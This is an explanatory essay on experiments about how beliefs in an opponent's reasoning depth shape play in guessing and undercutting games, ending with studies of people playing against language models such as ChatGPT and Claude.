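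The claim holds for the guessing game if a lower number counts as a higher action. Reversing everyone's scale in this way keeps the game one of strategic complements, and deeper reasoners then choose higher actions. This fits the ordinary sense in which undercutting is aggressive. But "more aggressive" then just means "in whichever direction deeper reasoners go", so one has to know that direction before using the claim to predict anything.

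Ebrahimi and colleagues also apply the theorem to platforms such as Kaggle, where people compete to build the best predictive model. They suggest showing each participant only her close rivals, so that she does not notice how weak most of the field is. But in a contest like this, a player may also give up if she thinks her rivals are too strong. The suggestion does not follow from the theorem, which is about complements, though it could work for a leader who would otherwise try less hard.

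### Students against graduates and computers

Several experiments have changed what people believe about their opponents' reasoning. In all of their games, players who reason further ahead choose lower numbers, so the experiments test whether people respond to such beliefs at all, but not whether they work harder or adopt more technology when they expect smarter rivals.

Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012), in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, had 329 undergraduates play the guessing game for a prize of $10. One group played against each other, eight at a time. A second group played against seven economics graduate students, who had made their choices a few days earlier. The experimenters told this group that the graduate students had training in such games. A third group played against seven computers that chose at random. The best reply to the computers is 31.8, slightly less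 than two thirds of 50 because a player's own number counts in the average.

| Opponents | Subjects | Mean guess | Median guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other undergraduates | 91 | 35.1 | 33 |
| Graduate students | 99 | 28.6 | 27 |
| Random computers | 85 | 34.3 | 33 |

Guesses were lower against graduates than against undergraduates, as predicted, but the difference was only marginally significant in a rank test on all subjects ($p=0.078$). Guesses against computers should have been higher than against undergraduates, but their mean was slightly lower. However, the share of guesses between 30 and 37, where a level-1 player would guess, rose from 25% against undergraduates to 49% against computers. Deeper reasoners should also choose in this range against computers, because they have no thinking opponent to outguess.

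The other 51% of subjects knew exactly how their opponents would choose but still did not come close to the best reply, so wrong beliefs about other people cannot explain their choices. They seem not to have been reasoning strategically, and we should not expect them to respond to news about an opponent.

A fourth group of 54 students confirmed this. Each gave eight numbers, one for each mix of seven opponents, from all computers to all graduates. The average fell from 38.6 to 30.8, by about 0.9 for each computer that a graduate replaced. But only about 43% of the students lowered their guesses as graduates replaced computers and never raised them. Their average fell from 34.3 to 16.2. Another 44% moved up and down without a pattern, with averages between 42 and 47. Most of the rest gave the same number each time.

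The form listed the eight groups in order, which may have prompted some students to write down a falling series. Agranov and colleagues reply that nearly half of the students did not do so. The others may still have been prompted, but there was a difference in the same direction between the separate groups of students who faced only graduates and those who faced only computers.

Level-k theory assumes that an undergraduate thinks nobody reasons further than she does, so it does not by itself predict how she plays against people who do. Agranov and colleagues add the assumption that she places graduates exactly one level above her. A level-2 student, who would choose 22 against her peers, then expects graduates to choose about 14 and chooses 9.5 herself. She therefore looks like a level-4 player against graduates and a level-1 player against random computers. Her guess is a poor measure of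 her ability unless we also know how far she thinks her opponents reason.

The low guesses against graduates also have more than one explanation. Even a brilliant graduate would choose a fairly high number if they expected ordinary opponents. A student who expects a low number must therefore believe both that the graduates are able and that they considered one another able. The fourth group's instructions stressed that the graduates had played among themselves, which probably changed both beliefs together. Playing against computers also changed both at once, because the computers had no beliefs and followed a public rule.

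### What does the opponent think of his opponent?

Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, designed an experiment to separate these beliefs. Two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra tokens, and if they name the same number, each gets 10 extra. Someone who ignores the opponent names 20. One step of reasoning leads to 19, two steps to 18, and so on down to 11, the equilibrium.

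In their theory, people reason as if they weighed the effort of each further step against what it might earn them. The number of steps a player works out limits how far ahead she can play. If she thinks her opponent is weaker, she plays below that limit, one step ahead of where she expects him to stop. If she thinks he is stronger, she plays at her limit, because she cannot respond to reasoning she has not worked out. Believing that he is even stronger therefore does not change her play.

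The subjects were 120 undergraduates in Barcelona. Half of the sessions divided them into students of maths and sciences and students of the humanities. The other half divided them into high and low scorers on a test of logic puzzles and strategic problems. Each student played in three situations:

1. Against someone from her own group.
2. Against someone from the other group.
3. Against a number that someone from the other group had chosen when playing within that group.

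The second and third situations differ only in whom the opponent believes he is facing. If a science student thinks that humanities students reason less far than she does, she should expect them to reason even less far when they face each other, and so name a higher number in the third situation. A humanities student should already be reasoning as far as she can in both. Everyone also played with the bonus for undercutting raised from 20 to 80 tokens. The table gives the mean numbers, combining the science students and high scorers as the group presumed stronger.

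| Group | Bonus | Own group | Other group | Other group, playing each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed stronger | 20 | 17.3 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Presumed stronger | 80 | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.9 |
| Presumed weaker | 20 | 16.9 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| Presumed weaker | 80 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.5 |

With the small bonus, the stronger group's play changed as predicted, from 17.3 to 17.7 to 18.0. The whole change is significant at the 1% level, but the first step is significant only at the 10% level, and the second, which isolates beliefs about beliefs, is not significant. With the large bonus, the second step was significant but in the opposite direction. The weaker group hardly reacted to the opponent, which is consistent with a ceiling but would also happen if they ignored the labels. The experiment therefore gives modest evidence that people respond to an opponent's ability, and little evidence that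 they respond to the opponent's beliefs about them.

Alaoui and Penta suggest that the stronger group stopped distinguishing between opponents at high stakes because they expected everyone to think hard for that much money. This is possible, but the effects were already small at low stakes.

Raising the bonus lowered mean choices by 0.5 to 1.4, a shift at least as large as the one from changing the opponent. Alaoui and Penta read this as deeper reasoning. But if a player is unsure what her opponent will do, a larger bonus can also lower her best choice without changing her reasoning or beliefs. Suppose she expects her opponent to choose 15, 14, 13, 12 and 11 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. With a bonus of 20, her best choice is 20, because her chance of winning the bonus is too small to make up for the tokens she would give up by choosing a lower number. With a bonus of 80,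 her best choice is 13.

The same example shows that expecting a deeper reasoner can push a player's number up. If she were certain that her opponent would name 15, she would name 14. But if she comes to think that he may go even lower, and does not know how far, she names 20, just as someone who had not thought at all might. The best reply to a known number rises with that number, but the payoffs lack single crossing, so her best reply need not fall even when her beliefs shift toward lower numbers in the likelihood ratio order. Alaoui and Penta looked for such moves to 20 when they compared each student's choices at the two stakes. They found few large jumps to or from 20, so this probably does not explain much of their data.

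### Playing against language models

People have less experience of how a language model will play than of how a student will. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students in Edinburgh played the guessing game in groups of three for a prize of £3. Each student first played against two other students and later against ChatGPT (version 3.5) and Claude (version 2), without learning any results in between.

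The mean guess fell from 29 against people to 23 against the models ($p=0.004$). Half of the students chose a lower number against the models, by 18 on average, while 38% chose a higher one, by 7 on average. The share who chose 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Students who had reasoned well about the game in other tasks were more likely to choose 0 against the models, though this difference was only marginally significant ($p=0.066$).

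If these students thought that the models reasoned further than people, their choices moved as the theory predicts. But every student faced the models last, so part of the fall may have come from understanding the game better by then. In one of the four sessions, the game against two people was the first task. Without that session, the difference in means shrinks to 4.1 and is no longer significant ($p=0.153$). The rise in zeros, from 5.6% to 16.7%, holds up better, but with fewer subjects it is only marginally significant ($p=0.066$). Having half of the students play the models first would have been a better check.

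Barak and Costa-Gomes also asked the students to explain their choices. Of the 11 who chose 0 against the models, six wrote that the models would be able to reason their way to 0. Four wrote that the models would cooperate, so that everyone would choose the same number and share the prize. The first belief is about the models' ability and the second is about their motives, but both led to the same choice. We can distinguish these beliefs only from the written answers, and people do not always know or report their reasons. In a game where cooperation and deep reasoning call for different actions, the two groups might well have changed their choices in opposite directions.

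Both models chose 50, as a level-0 player does on average. The students who expected deep reasoning were wrong, but the mistake didn't hurt their results, because every number from 0 to 49 wins against two opponents who choose 50. The models date from 2023, and more recent ones reason far better, so the same belief would be more reasonable today. How people play against current models, however, depends on what people believe about them, not on what the models can do.

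A newer experiment, reported in *Descriptions of artificial opponents shape human competitive behaviour* (2026), varies this belief directly. Online participants read that they might face a human, "an AI trained to imitate humans", "an AI trained to play optimally" or just "an AI". Those who read only "an AI" faced either the imitating or the optimising program. Researchers can therefore compare people who all know that their opponent is artificial but have been told different things about how well it plays. In Edinburgh, the change from students to language models altered both the opponent's nature and its presumed ability. Participants in the newer experiment must still guess how the program predicts they will play.
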